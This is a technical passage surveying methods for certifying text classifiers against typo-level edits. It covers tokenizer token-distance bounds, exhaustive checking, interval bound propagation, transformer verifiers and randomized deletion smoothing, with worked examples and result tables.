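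A text of 1,000 bytes has at most 1,000 tokens, so one edit can change at most about 1,000 tokens. By the same reasoning, the refined bound for GPT-2 is no tighter than the limit set by the text's length for any text shorter than 12 million bytes. Even if the table had no self-pairs, the sharper theorem's bound would be 75,001 tokens.

A better proof cannot remove the m² growth, because Nidhögg constructs ordered tables in which the distance grows as m²/10. With 100 merges, one inserted letter changes 1,112 tokens. But the text in that example contains runs of 2⁶² letters, more than four quintillion each. The worst case over all texts is therefore a poor guide to the texts a classifier receives, which is another reason to compute the constant for each input.

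A program can decide in polynomial time whether the token distance has a limit for any table, ordered or not, but finding that limit takes time exponential in its value. Nidhögg computed the limit for all 308,816 ordered, proper tables with five merges over two letters. The largest distance was 11 tokens, and the computation took hours and up to 42 gigabytes of memory. The paper's GPT-2 measurements cover boundary movement and appended text instead of this limit.

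### Boundaries that the surrounding text cannot remove

Even in a long piece, an edit's effect on the tokens is limited if the piece contains places where a token boundary must fall whatever the surrounding text. Such a place works like a space between words. In BPE, no merge crosses it in either the original or the edited text, so the text on each side is tokenized as if it stood alone. An edit to the left of the place therefore does not change the tokens to its right, as long as it leaves the characters that force the boundary intact.

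The simplest such places are pairs of characters that never occur together inside a token. Only the letter pairs lo, ow, we and er occur inside tokens of the toy vocabulary, so the other 672 of the 676 possible pairs always have a boundary between their letters. In "lowerslower", the pairs rs and sl separate the two copies of "lower", and typing an x after the first l gives l|x|o|w|er|s|lower. The distance is 5, the same as for "lower" alone. Some fast tokenizers use this test to divide a text for parallel processing. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, most common letter pairs occur in some token, so it takes a longer window of characters to force a boundary.

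Deciding whether a given window does so means checking infinitely many surrounding texts, but *Finitely Verifiable Segmentation* (Nidhögg, 2026) reduces the problem to a finite search. It starts with a verifier, a finite automaton that reads a text together with one bit per byte, set to 1 if a token boundary follows that byte. The automaton accepts exactly when the bits mark the tokenizer's own boundaries. It only has to recognise a correct split, which is easier than producing one. For a tokenizer that always takes the longest match from the vocabulary {ab, b}, the text "bab" splits as b|ab, so the verifier accepts it only with the bits 1, 0, 0.

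For a window W and an offset o, the program checks whether the token covering the last byte of W always starts exactly o bytes into W. It runs the verifier alongside a second automaton that picks out one occurrence of W and records the bits there, then searches the combined automaton for an accepting path with the wrong bits at W. Any such path gives a counterexample. If none exists, the boundary is certain in every text that the tokenizer can process. With the vocabulary {ab, b}, a token always starts at the first letter of the window "ab". This is not true of the window "b", and the counterexample is the text "ab", where the b lies inside a token.

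The same method decides whether two tokenizers split every text the same way and, if they don't, returns a text they split differently. It also covers some combined pipelines, including ones that first split the text where the character class changes, such as from letters to digits. The guarantee requires the automaton itself. Nidhögg proves that no general procedure can answer these questions given only an ordinary program and a promise that a suitable automaton exists.

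For BPE, these windows give a practical bound, which is the number of bytes between the nearest forced boundaries on either side of the edit, found using only characters that the edit leaves unchanged. With GPT-2's table, the left side needs no window because the change never extends more than 129 bytes back. The right side depends on the text. A row of l's or, for the later tables, a row of spaces contains no forced boundary, so the count runs to the end of the row. Nidhögg's left-ripple paper shows that, in general, boundary movement has a limit exactly when there is some width such that every stretch of text that wide contains a forced boundary.

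### Re-tokenizing part of a text exactly

A program can measure the effect of a particular edit by tokenizing the edited text and comparing the two token sequences, so this case needs no general bound. Berglund and van der Merwe show how to update the tokenization without redoing the whole text. Their method relies on the fact that if two correct BPE tokenizations share a token, joining the first up to and including that token with the part of the second after it gives another correct tokenization.

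To join two tokenized texts, the program takes the last token of the left text and the first token of the right text, and tokenizes their combined characters. If the outermost tokens come out unchanged, it keeps everything beyond them. If not, it includes one more token on the side that changed and tries again. For example, "low" is one token in the toy tokenizer and "ers" is er|s. The first attempt combines "low" and "er" and gives "lower", so the right-hand token has changed. The second attempt adds the s and gives lower|s. The s is unchanged, so the program stops. A substitution in the middle of a text takes two joins, one on each side of the changed character.

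Finding the exact constant for a single edit therefore takes little computation. A piece of 6 bytes over an alphabet of 100 one-byte characters has 1,294 neighbours, and the program only has to tokenize them, without running the neural network. For edits to spaces, it also needs the adjacent pieces. The number of neighbours grows quickly with k, so the bound from piece length is more practical for larger k.

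Zhang and Cao built a system of this kind for language model servers. Coding assistants resend a long transcript with each request and add a median of about 1,400 characters, so tokenizing everything each time wastes work. The server keeps the old tokens and tokenizes only a small window around the addition. Its output must equal the reference tokenizer's output on the full text. For example, when a transcript ends in "pipe" and the addition begins with "line", the server must replace the old token with Llama 3.1's single token for "pipeline".

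Zhang and Cao found counterexamples to every fixed window size they tried, so they use the window only to look for a place to join. They accept the place if a separate check, derived from the rules of that tokenizer family, shows that text on one side cannot affect how the pre-tokenizer splits text on the other. Otherwise the system widens the window and, if necessary, tokenizes everything. A failed check therefore slows tokenization but never produces wrong tokens. In replayed sessions, 56,049 of 56,052 additions passed the check at the first window, the other three passed after one widening, and none needed full tokenization.

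Zhang and Cao then tested 17 tokenizer families with 15 billion comparisons of split and unsplit text, a 12.4-terabyte corpus and more than 93,000 replayed steps of coding sessions. They found no difference from the reference. In operation, a background process also re-tokenizes a sample of requests in full. These tests can reveal a mistake in the code or the reasoning, but only the check covers untested texts.

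Zhang and Cao's review of earlier systems shows how such mistakes arise. LoPT, which tokenizes a long text in segments, has a theorem that guarantees correct results under a stated condition, but according to Zhang and Cao, the configuration in its experiments does not meet it. Gigatoken, a fast open-source tokenizer, relies on its boundaries being stable. It differed from the reference in 558 of 41.8 billion comparisons. Every mismatch that Zhang and Cao kept for analysis came from the two programs using different versions of the Unicode character data, not from how Gigatoken divides the text. A bound on token distance can fail for the same reason if the proof describes one version of the character classes and the running tokenizer uses another.

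Llama 3's tokenizer also departs from its merge table, because it first looks up each whole piece in the vocabulary and applies merges only if the piece isn't there. Nidhögg found 588 vocabulary entries that the merges alone would leave in three or more parts. An edit that creates one of these entries produces a single token that the theorems about merges do not predict. The bound from piece length still holds, because it relies only on each token covering at least one byte.

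### WordPiece and Unigram

The piece-length argument also applies to WordPiece, with characters in place of bytes. The unknown token does not weaken it, because the distance from a word to that single token is at most the number of tokens the word had before the edit. For example, "bananas", tokenized as bana|na|s, is at distance 3 from the unknown token.

With the default settings of Hugging Face's BERT tokenizer, WordPiece has a constant that holds for all texts. The tokenizer replaces any word of more than 100 characters with the unknown token and treats each punctuation mark as a separate word. The worst single edit replaces a punctuation mark between two 100-character words with a letter, which turns up to 201 tokens into one. The constant is therefore at most 201, though the bound from word length is much smaller for ordinary words.

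Nidhögg's verifier method also handles WordPiece, with two cautions. WordPiece uses separate vocabulary entries for the start and the inside of a word, so when a forced boundary falls inside a word, the text to its right might get different tokens if it stood alone. The program can check separately whether the tokens would be the same. The guarantees cover only words that have a valid split, so a forced boundary can disappear when an edit turns the whole word into the unknown token.

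The piece-length bound also holds for Unigram, because if no token crosses a boundary between pieces, the most probable split of the text consists of the most probable splits of its pieces. The theorems about merges do not apply to Unigram. Berglund and van der Merwe leave it out, and the verifier paper analyzes longest-match tokenizers, BPE and WordPiece.

Results for BPE cannot be assumed to hold for Unigram tokenizers, as a small example shows. Suppose a Unigram vocabulary gives "ba" the probability 0.21, "ab" 0.20, and "a" and "b" 0.01 each. The best split of "ababa" is a|ba|ba, because "ba" is slightly more probable than "ab". Appending "b" changes every token. The best split becomes ab|ab|ab, because the alternative a|ba|ba|b needs two improbable single letters. The same happens when the original text has n copies of "ab" before its final "a", as long as 1.05ⁿ is less than 2,000, which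 holds up to n = 155. At n = 155, one appended letter changes all 156 tokens, with only four vocabulary entries involved. The change extends further if the probabilities of "ba" and "ab" are closer together.

In BPE, the number of merges limits how many earlier tokens an appended letter can change. In Unigram, the limit also depends on how close the probabilities of competing splits are. The character-pair test still works for Unigram. If no token contains a certain pair of adjacent characters, every possible split has a boundary between them, so the best split on one side doesn't depend on the other.

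## Checking every edited text, or bounding them all with intervals

Two proof methods need no bound on token distance. Exhaustive checking runs the model on every text in the perturbation set. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes intervals that contain the model's scores for all those texts at once.

### Running the model on every edited text

The program generates each text within k edits of x, tokenizes it, runs the network and compares the answer with f(x). If every answer matches f(x), x has a certificate of radius k. If one differs, the program has found a harmful edit and can stop. The result is exact, so no input fails because a bound is loose. The method works for any tokenizer, because the program uses the tokenizer exactly as the finished system does.

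The difficulty is the number of model runs. A text of n characters over an alphabet of q symbols has n(q − 1) substitutions, n(q − 1) + q distinct insertions and at most n distinct deletions, which makes at most

2nq − n + q

edited texts. For "lower" and 26 letters, this gives the 281 neighbours counted earlier. For n = 100 and q = 60 (roughly the letters in both cases plus some punctuation), it gives 11,960, so one short sentence takes about 12,000 model runs. A machine that classifies 1,000 texts a second needs 12 seconds.

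At two edits, the same sentence has about 70 million edited texts. Each of the 11,960 neighbours has about as many neighbours of its own, but most pairs of edits give the same text in either order, which roughly halves the count. Checking them all takes the machine nearly 20 hours. A test set of 1,000 sentences would take more than two years if all of them were robust. Fragile sentences take less time because the program stops at the first changed answer. Three edits would take about nine years per sentence.

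Re-tokenizing only the piece that an edit touches speeds up tokenization, but running the network takes most of the time. In BERT, each position draws on all the others in every layer, so one new token changes the internal vectors at every position and the program has to run the whole network again. In GPT-style models, positions draw only on earlier ones, so the program can reuse its results for the tokens before the edit. This saves about half the work on average, but checking every text with two edits is still infeasible.

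A larger saving is possible when many edited texts reach the network as the same input. A lower-casing normalizer does this on a small scale, and *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes a much stronger version. It clusters the 100,000 most frequent English words so that words sharing misspellings are grouped together. Before BERT's tokenizer sees the text, a program replaces each word with the most common word in its cluster. A misspelling gets the same replacement as the most frequent word it could have come from.

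Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one edit in every word, including swapping two neighbouring letters, but not change the first or last letter. Under these rules, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants, and the average film review in SST-2 has about 10⁹⁷. Yet for 66% of the SST-2 reviews, all the variants turn into a single text after replacement, so one model run is enough to check them all. The same is true of 25% of examples in RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Jones and colleagues counted an input as a failure if it had more than 10,000 possible replacement texts, which happened for 0.009% of test examples.

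Across six tasks, their best system classified 71.3% of inputs correctly under every allowed misspelling. Its accuracy on clean text was 76.1%, against 86.2% for ordinary BERT, because the replacement also merges words that differ in meaning. The guarantee depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do. When allowed to edit first letters, Charmer succeeded against a defence that groups spellings in this way, as described earlier.

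### Interval bounds on a character-level network

IBP came to text classification from image recognition. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, applied it to networks that read single characters, so there was no tokenizer to deal with. (This is Po-Sen Huang's group at DeepMind, not the group behind *CERT-ED*.)

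They allowed only the neighbouring-key substitutions described earlier, with one possible replacement for each letter. The review "you 've seen them a million times ." has 26 letters, so it has 26 variants with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three.

The network looks up 150 numbers for each character and joins them into one long list. A convolutional layer applies 100 filters, each computing weighted sums over five neighbouring characters at a time. A ReLU activation function replaces negative results with zero. The network averages the results over all positions, and a last layer turns the averages into a score for each class.

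The proof starts with a region that contains every allowed input. For example, each character in a two-character text might have a one-number embedding, 0 for the original and 1 for its replacement. The original text is the point (0, 0), and the texts with one typo are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The smallest box around these three points is the unit square, which also contains (1, 1), the text with both typos. For a text of 200 characters, the box around all the texts with one typo would also contain a text with 200 typos.

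Huang and colleagues therefore used the convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of the points. In the example it is a triangle, and (1, 1) lies outside it. To allow up to δ typos, they moved each corner δ times as far from the original text. With δ = 2 the corners are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and (1, 1), the text with both typos, is the midpoint of the last two. This works for any δ because each substitution changes only its own character's coordinates, so the changes add up. The enlarged region also includes points such as (2, 0) that do not correspond to any text.

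A weighted sum over a convex hull reaches its minimum and maximum at corners, so the program runs the first layer on each corner and records every neuron's smallest and largest values. This still works after ReLU, which never reverses the order of two values. For a neuron that adds the two coordinates in the example, one typo gives the interval [0, 1], while the box would give [0, 2].

From the second layer on, the program works only with intervals. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 3. Its value is lowest when a = 1 and b = 3 and highest when a = 2 and b = 0, so its interval is [−1, 4]. ReLU turns this into [0, 4]. The certificate holds if the correct class's final interval lies above all the others.

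The intervals are loose because they ignore how the values depend on each other. If a and b both lie between 1 and 2 and are always equal, a − b is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. Such errors build up from layer to layer. According to Huang and colleagues, IBP could verify few inputs for networks they had trained normally.

To address this, they trained the network for verification. The training loss combined the usual classification loss with a second loss computed from the worst scores that the intervals allow, with the correct class at its lower bound and the others at their upper bounds. Training began with the usual loss alone and gradually raised the weight of the second loss to 75%, which favours network parameters that keep the intervals narrow.

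The table shows results on film reviews (SST) with up to three typos and news items (AG News) with up to two. "Attacked" is accuracy against HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's gradients to choose substitutions. "Exhaustive" is the share of inputs that the network classified correctly in every allowed variant.

| Training | SST clean | SST attacked | SST exhaustive | AG clean | AG attacked | AG exhaustive |
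|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| Random typos added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

With adversarial training on SST, the model was nearly as accurate on typos chosen by HotFlip as on clean text, but exhaustive checking found a harmful variant for most of the same reviews. For example, HotFlip missed that changing "seen" to "sern" flipped the model's prediction for one review from negative to positive. Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points, but accuracy under exhaustive checking was within about one point of that lower clean accuracy.

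The 73.1% comes from exhaustive checking, not from the interval proof, but Huang and colleagues report that IBP verified nearly as many reviews for the network trained this way. It needed the equivalent of two runs of the network per review, whatever the number of typos. Exhaustive checking needed up to 1,436,026 runs for a single SST review at three typos, and was infeasible on AG News beyond two. (Abad Rocamora and colleagues later timed both methods against their own, which relies on a Lipschitz constant.)

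These results are for very small networks, with one convolutional layer and one or more simple layers after it. Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to become looser with more layers.

### Where a subword tokenizer breaks the method

All the edited texts must be points in the same space to form a convex hull. In a character-level network, substituting a character leaves the length of the input list unchanged. But with the toy tokenizer, the substitution that gives "lowar" turns one token into three. At 768 numbers per token, as in the smallest version of GPT-2, the list grows from 768 numbers to 2,304. Lists of different lengths can't be averaged, so the two texts have no convex hull.

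Padding the shorter lists with empty tokens lets the program build a hull for one edit, but the rule for several edits fails. An added token shifts all the later ones, so edits no longer change separate coordinates and their effects no longer add up. To get the right corners for two edits, the program would have to list all 70 million texts, which IBP is meant to avoid.

The intervals also become very wide. Across the single edits to "lower", 29 of the toy vocabulary's 30 tokens (all except "er") appear in the first position, so the box for that position must contain nearly the whole embedding table. In a real vocabulary, the misspellings of one word produce tokens from only a small part of the table. But the embedding lookup doesn't depend on spelling, so those tokens can still have vectors that are far apart.

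An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests how much this distance matters. They tested synonyms instead of typos, and replaced ordinary word embeddings with ones that place synonyms close together. The share of examples that IBP could verify rose by up to 33.2%, with the largest gain for a normally trained network and one substitution. No comparable embedding table places "lower" near the three-token sequence low|a|r, and a table of single tokens could not.

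Jones and colleagues gave tokenization and BERT's activation function, GELU, as their two reasons why they could not use certified training as a baseline for BERT. GELU falls slightly below zero before it rises, so the ends of an input interval do not always give the ends of the output interval. Tokenization also ruled out the standard form of adversarial training, in which a gradient search moves the input step by step, because different misspellings give different numbers of tokens.

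The activation function is a smaller obstacle than depth. GELU has a single lowest point, about −0.17 at an input of −0.75, so a program can find its exact range on any interval by checking the two ends, plus the lowest point if the interval contains it. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, report that IBP typically cannot certify useful robustness for networks of more than about ten layers. BERT's base version has 12 transformer layers, each with several operations that widen the intervals.

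### Verifiers for transformers

BERT and GPT are transformers, networks built around attention. Each position computes a score for every position it can read from, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. Both the scores and the averages involve products of two quantities that depend on the input, so a verifier has to bound products as well as weighted sums.

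In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the first verifier for this architecture. They replaced fixed intervals with linear bounds, which are tighter because they track how each value depends on the input. They bound a product xy between two planes. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the lower plane is 0 and the upper plane is x. The upper plane is valid because y is at most 1, but at x = 1 and y = 0 it gives 1, while the true product is 0.

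*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reduces this error with a second plane. In the example, y is also a valid upper bound, and so is any mixture (1 − α)x + αy with α between 0 and 1. At x = 1 and y = 0, the mixture gives 1 − α, which is closer to the true value. One version of the method chooses α for each product by a simple rule, and another optimizes all the α values together, much as one trains a network.

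They tested transformers with one to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT, on film and business reviews. The optimized version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as those from Shi and colleagues' method, but it was much slower. For the six-layer model on SST, the search for the largest radius took 974 seconds on average, compared with 11 for the older method. On TinyBERT, it took 281 seconds, compared with 4.

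The certified region in both papers is a ball around embedding vectors at fixed positions, and Liu and colleagues changed one word at a time in their experiments. This region excludes every misspelling that changes the number of tokens. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may also contain few meaningful words, because their method skips the step that turns words into vectors.

Other work has made the bounds more precise. DeepT, a verifier from 2021, replaces boxes with zonotopes, which are shapes with parallel opposite faces that can represent dependencies between values. It can handle larger transformers than the 2020 method, but its regions are again balls around embeddings. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) improves the bounds for softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights.

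Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, asked which part of attention makes verification hard. An attention head compares a vector from one position, called the query, with vectors from the positions it attends to. When the query and the other tokens can all vary within boxes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. When the attacker instead chooses from a list of token substitutions, a program can find the exact worst case efficiently.

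A list of tokens fits the typo problem better than a ball does, because a program can list the tokens that a misspelling produces. But the result covers only substitutions at fixed positions and bounds the output of only one head. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 heads with other layers between them, so combining the exact worst cases of the heads does not give an exact result for the model's answer. In tests on all 144 heads, Ataei's more general bound was typically four to twenty times tighter than standard linear bounds.

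Some verifiers do allow edits that change the input's length. Casadio and colleagues describe ARC, a 2021 method for LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read their input in order. The user specifies the allowed edits as string transformations, such as deleting or duplicating a word. Edited texts with the same beginning lead to the same internal state, so ARC stores that state and bounds the possible continuations together. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni extended the approach in 2024 by showing that a one-layer, GPT-style transformer is equivalent to a two-layer recurrent network.

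In principle, re-segmentation fits this scheme, because replacing the token "lower" with low|a|r is also a string transformation. But a program would have to list the possible replacements for every token, and the bounds would have to stay tight through many layers instead of one. Research on IBP for recurrent networks continues, for example in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026).

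### Proving a region of sentence-embedding space

Starting the proof later in the model avoids the length problem. A sentence encoder such as Sentence-BERT turns a text of any length into one vector of fixed size, which a small classifier can then take as input. "Lower" and "lowar" become points in the same space, even if they have different numbers of tokens.

Casadio and colleagues use this arrangement. They take a sentence, generate altered versions by changing characters or words or by rephrasing it, and run the encoder on each version. They then draw a box around the resulting points, rotated to fit them more closely, and use a verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. The classifier in their experiments has two layers and takes 30 numbers as input, so even exact verifiers can handle it. The proof does not cover the tokenizer or the encoder.

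A proof for the box covers an edited text only if the encoder maps that text to a vector inside the box. The box was drawn around a sample of edited texts whose character changes were random, affected only words of three or more characters, and left first and last letters alone. An attacker may choose a misspelling outside the sample, which the encoder may place outside the box.

To measure the problem, Casadio and colleagues generated new altered sentences and counted how many fell inside any of their boxes. One dataset contains questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other contains medical queries. Each cube in the table extends a fixed distance in every direction from an original sentence, while the other boxes enclose altered versions of the sentences. The verifier is ERAN, which uses tighter bounds than IBP.

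| Dataset | Region | Regions proved | New sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | cube, distance 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot | cube, distance 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Robot | box around word changes | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical | cube, distance 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical | cube, distance 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical | box around rephrasings | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The verifier proved nearly all of the small medical cubes (third column), but only 10 of 11,209 new sentences fell inside them. Larger regions contain more sentences but are harder to prove. Boxes fitted to altered sentences contain more new sentences than cubes of distance 0.05, and the verifier proves a larger share of them. Training the classifier against the worst points in such boxes helps further. With that training and Marabou, an exact verifier, the proved share reached 45.12% for the robot boxes and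 82.24% for the medical ones.

Even in the best case, more than half of the new sentences lay outside every box. The last column also includes sentences in boxes that the verifier failed to prove, so the share with a guarantee may be lower. The new sentences were random alterations of several kinds, so they provide little evidence about whether the boxes would contain a misspelling chosen by a determined attacker.

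Running the encoder on every text in the perturbation set and drawing the box around all the results would close the gap, but it would also make the box unnecessary for certifying those texts. For a sentence of 100 characters and one edit, this takes about 12,000 encoder runs, which account for nearly all the computation. Running the small classifier on the resulting vectors would then show exactly whether any of the edits changes the prediction. The box could fail where this exact check succeeds, because it also contains vectors that no edited text produces.

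## Adding random noise before the text is tokenized

Exhaustive checking requires running the model on every edited text, and interval bounds require tracking each edit's effects through the tokenizer and every layer of the network. Randomized smoothing avoids both because its proof uses only the system's answers on randomly altered copies of the raw text.

### The tokenizer inside the black box

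Let h(z) = g(T(z)) be the ordinary classifier, including its tokenizer. The smoothed classifier returns the class that h assigns to the largest share of random copies z.

Suppose that, for two texts x and x′, a fraction q of the random copies follows the same distribution. Since h gives identical copies identical answers, this fraction contributes equally to the votes for x and x′, so no class's share can differ between the two texts by more than 1 − q. This bound doesn't depend on how T splits the copies into tokens, so the proof needs no tokenizer constant, even though a typo may turn one token into five.

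Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) used this property early on, in *SAFER*, to certify BERT, which interval methods could not handle. Their program replaces each word at random with a related word, and the certificate covers an attacker who replaces any number of words with synonyms from a fixed table. On IMDB, the smoothed BERT reached a certified accuracy of 87.35%, compared with 79.74% for the best interval method, which used a small convolutional network. The procedure also worked unchanged on a network that reads characters, but the certificate still covers only synonym replacements, not typos.

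A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to a system that runs h once on the unaltered text. The deployed system must therefore make the noisy copies and take the vote.

### Random deletion

The noise has to make the copies of "lower" and "lowar" overlap, even though edits can change the length of a text. RS-Del, the 2023 malware method, does this using only deletions. It deletes each unit of the input independently with probability p and keeps the rest in order. A unit can be a byte, a character or a word, but for now we use characters.

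The longest common subsequence of two texts is the longest string you can get from both by deleting characters. For "lower" and "lowar", it is "lowr". The program deletes the e from "lower" with probability p, and the a from "lowar" with the same probability. In either case, the copy is then a random selection of letters from "lowr". A fraction p of the copies therefore follows the same distribution for both words, so the share of copies assigned to any class can differ between the words by at most 1 − p.

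If the attacker substitutes r characters, the two texts still have a common subsequence that leaves out at most r characters of each. The program deletes all of those with probability at least pʳ, so no share differs by more than 1 − pʳ. Let μ be the winning class's share of the votes on the original text and μ′ the runner-up's. In the worst case the winner loses 1 − pʳ and the runner-up gains as much. The answer stays the same if

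μ − (1 − pʳ) > μ′ + (1 − pʳ).

Solving for r gives the certified radius in *CERT-ED*, where Huang and colleagues adapted the malware method to text:

r = ⌊ logₚ ( (2 + μ′ − μ) / 2 ) ⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down. The logarithm has base p, the deletion probability.

For example, if p = 0.9, μ = 0.98 and μ′ = 0.02, the fraction is (2 + 0.02 − 0.98) / 2 = 0.52. Its logarithm to base 0.9 is 6.2, so the radius is 6. As a check, 0.9⁶ is about 0.531, so six substitutions can move each share by at most 0.469. The winner then keeps at least 0.511 and the runner-up reaches at most 0.489, but these bounds cross with a seventh substitution.

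Insertions and deletions change the bounds less than substitutions do. Suppose the shares above belong to "lower" and the attacker adds an s. With probability 0.9 the program deletes the s, and the copies are then distributed exactly like those of "lower". The winner's share is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882, and the runner-up's is at most 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.118. After a substitution, the bounds are 0.88 and 0.12. If the attacker instead deletes the last letter of "lower", they are about 0.978 and 0.022. Substitutions remain the worst case for any mixture of r edits, so the formula covers all three operations.

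Huang and colleagues explain in *RS-Del* that deletions alone protect against insertions and substitutions because the noise does not have to imitate the attacker, as long as texts a few edits apart produce similar copies. Deletion also shortens the copies, so each model run takes less computation. The usual proof for randomized smoothing finds the exact worst case over all possible classifiers h, but they found this intractable for edit distance. They instead use common subsequences to derive a safe bound, so the true radius may be larger.

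The 2023 formula used only the winner's share and allowed for all other votes going to one rival. Using the runner-up's share can increase the radius when there are more than two classes. At p = 0.9, with 70% of the votes for the winner and 10% for the runner-up, the older formula gives a radius of 2 and the newer one gives 3.

A text of n characters has 2ⁿ possible deletion patterns, so the program estimates the shares from samples. *CERT-ED* uses 1,000 copies to choose the answer and another 4,000 to compute a lower bound on μ and an upper bound on μ′. Putting these bounds into the formula gives a certificate that holds with 95% confidence. This takes 5,000 model runs per text at any radius, fewer than exhaustive checking needs for a single edit to a 100-character sentence.

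### A limit set by the deletion rate

Even if every copy gets the same answer, so that μ = 1 and μ′ = 0, the formula requires pʳ to be at least one half. The radius therefore cannot exceed 6 at p = 0.9. Certifying a single edit requires deleting at least half of the text, and in practice slightly more, because a finite sample cannot prove that a vote is unanimous. Huang and colleagues found a median radius of 0 on all five of their datasets at a deletion rate of 50%.

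This limit causes a problem for short texts. If the program deletes each word with 90% probability, a six-word message loses all its words 53% of the time. The classifier gives every empty copy the same class, so that class wins the vote. Every message of six words or fewer therefore gets the same class as an empty message. The certificate for such a message is valid, but the predicted class doesn't depend on the message's words.

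### Characters, words or tokens

The formula gives a radius in whatever unit the program deletes. That unit determines how many typos the certificate covers and how readable the copies are.

When the noise deletes characters, a radius of 6 covers six character edits without any conversion. But the model has to classify text that has lost 90% of its characters. On average, "the lower house passed it" keeps two or three of its 25 characters. A five-letter word stays intact in about one of 100,000 noisy copies, and the tokenizer splits the remaining characters into fragments that rarely occur in ordinary text. Even at a deletion rate of 50%, the word stays intact about 3% of the time. Huang and colleagues point out that CERT-ED also works with characters as the unit, but all their experiments delete words.

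Deleting whole words leaves the remaining words intact, so the tokenizer can split them as usual. The radius is then measured in word edits, where a word is an unbroken run of non-whitespace characters. One character edit amounts to at most two word edits, as proved below.

Let A be the run of non-space characters immediately before the edit, and B the run immediately after it. Either may be empty. Words outside the stretch from A through B stay the same. Both before and after the edit, this stretch contains at most two words if a space separates A and B, and at most one otherwise. The edit therefore replaces at most two words with at most two others, which takes at most two word edits. If the edit does not add, remove or replace a space, the stretch has at most one word before and after, so one word edit is enough.

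Each character edit amounts to at most two word edits, so k character edits amount to at most 2k. A radius of 6 words therefore covers any three character edits, or any six if the attacker cannot add or remove spaces.

The third option is to tokenize first and then delete tokens. The noise then acts on T(x), so the tokenizer is no longer part of the black-box model. The radius counts token edits, and the proof must divide it by the tokenizer constant to convert it to character edits. The toy tokenizer's constant for "lower" is 5, so a radius of 6 token edits covers one character edit.

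The table compares the options. Its last three columns give the deletion rate that the program must exceed to certify one, two or three character edits, assuming a unanimous vote.

| Unit deleted | Cost of one character edit | Character edits covered by a radius of 6 | Rate for 1 edit | Rate for 2 edits | Rate for 3 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1 | 6 | 50.0% | 70.7% | 79.4% |
| Words, spaces fixed | 1 | 6 | 50.0% | 70.7% | 79.4% |
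| Words, any edit | 2 | 3 | 70.7% | 84.1% | 89.1% |
| Tokens, constant of 5 | 5 | 1 | 87.1% | 93.3% | 95.5% |

For ordinary English words, the piece-length bound was about 6 to 10 tokens per edit. At 10 tokens, the program would have to delete more than 93% of the tokens to certify a single typo, so words are usually the better unit for languages that put spaces between them. Chinese doesn't, so a whole sentence can count as one "word". The conversion is still valid, but the program would usually delete the entire sentence, which makes characters a better unit for Chinese.

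### Conditions for the conversion

The word-level argument assumes that the classifier's answer depends only on the sequence of words. In *AdaptDel*, described below, the program splits the text at whitespace, deletes words, joins the rest back into a string and passes that string to the subword tokenizer. This satisfies the assumption if the program always joins the words in the same way, for instance with single spaces. If it kept the original spacing, an attacker could add a second space between two words, which would change the input to GPT-2's tokenizer without changing any word. The certificate would not cover that edit.

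The program and the proof must also use the same definition of a space. If the program also splits at tabs, line breaks or non-breaking spaces, the lower count of one word edit per typo applies only when the attacker can't type or remove any of them.

Fixed blocks of five characters, for example, would not work as units because one inserted character shifts the contents of every later block. Words split at whitespace avoid this because an edit affects only the words next to it. Bytes also work, but replacing a letter with an emoji can take four byte edits, so a radius of 6 bytes covers only one such replacement.

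Token deletion has a stricter condition, because the tokenizer constant must hold at every step of the chain of edits. Searching all the neighbours of x gives the largest token distance for the first edit only, since the second edit starts from one of those neighbours, where the distance may be larger.

For example, in "the lower house passed it", replacing the space before "passed" with a letter gave a bound of 13 tokens. If the attacker then also replaces the space before "house", three words form a piece of 19 bytes, and the bound for the second edit is 19 tokens. Doubling the first bound is safe here only because the two edits affect the same stretch of text. In general, the proof needs either a constant that holds for every text within k − 1 edits of x, or a direct bound on the token distance after all k edits. Here the direct bound is 19 tokens, which is less than the sum of the bounds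 for the two edits.

Neither conversion uses random samples. If the original certificate holds with 95% confidence, so does the certificate in character edits.

### Results on malware

The first experiments with random deletion used bytes. Huang and colleagues applied RS-Del to MalConv, a convolutional network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program and classifies it as malicious or benign. They trained the network on files with randomly deleted bytes, because networks trained on complete inputs usually do poorly on heavily altered ones.

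The table gives their results on the Sleipnir2 dataset. The second column, calculated from the formula, is the largest possible radius at each deletion rate.

| Deletion rate | Largest possible radius | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 98.9% | – |
| 90% | 6 | 97.1% | 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 97.8% | 13 |
| 97% | 22 | 97.4% | 22 |
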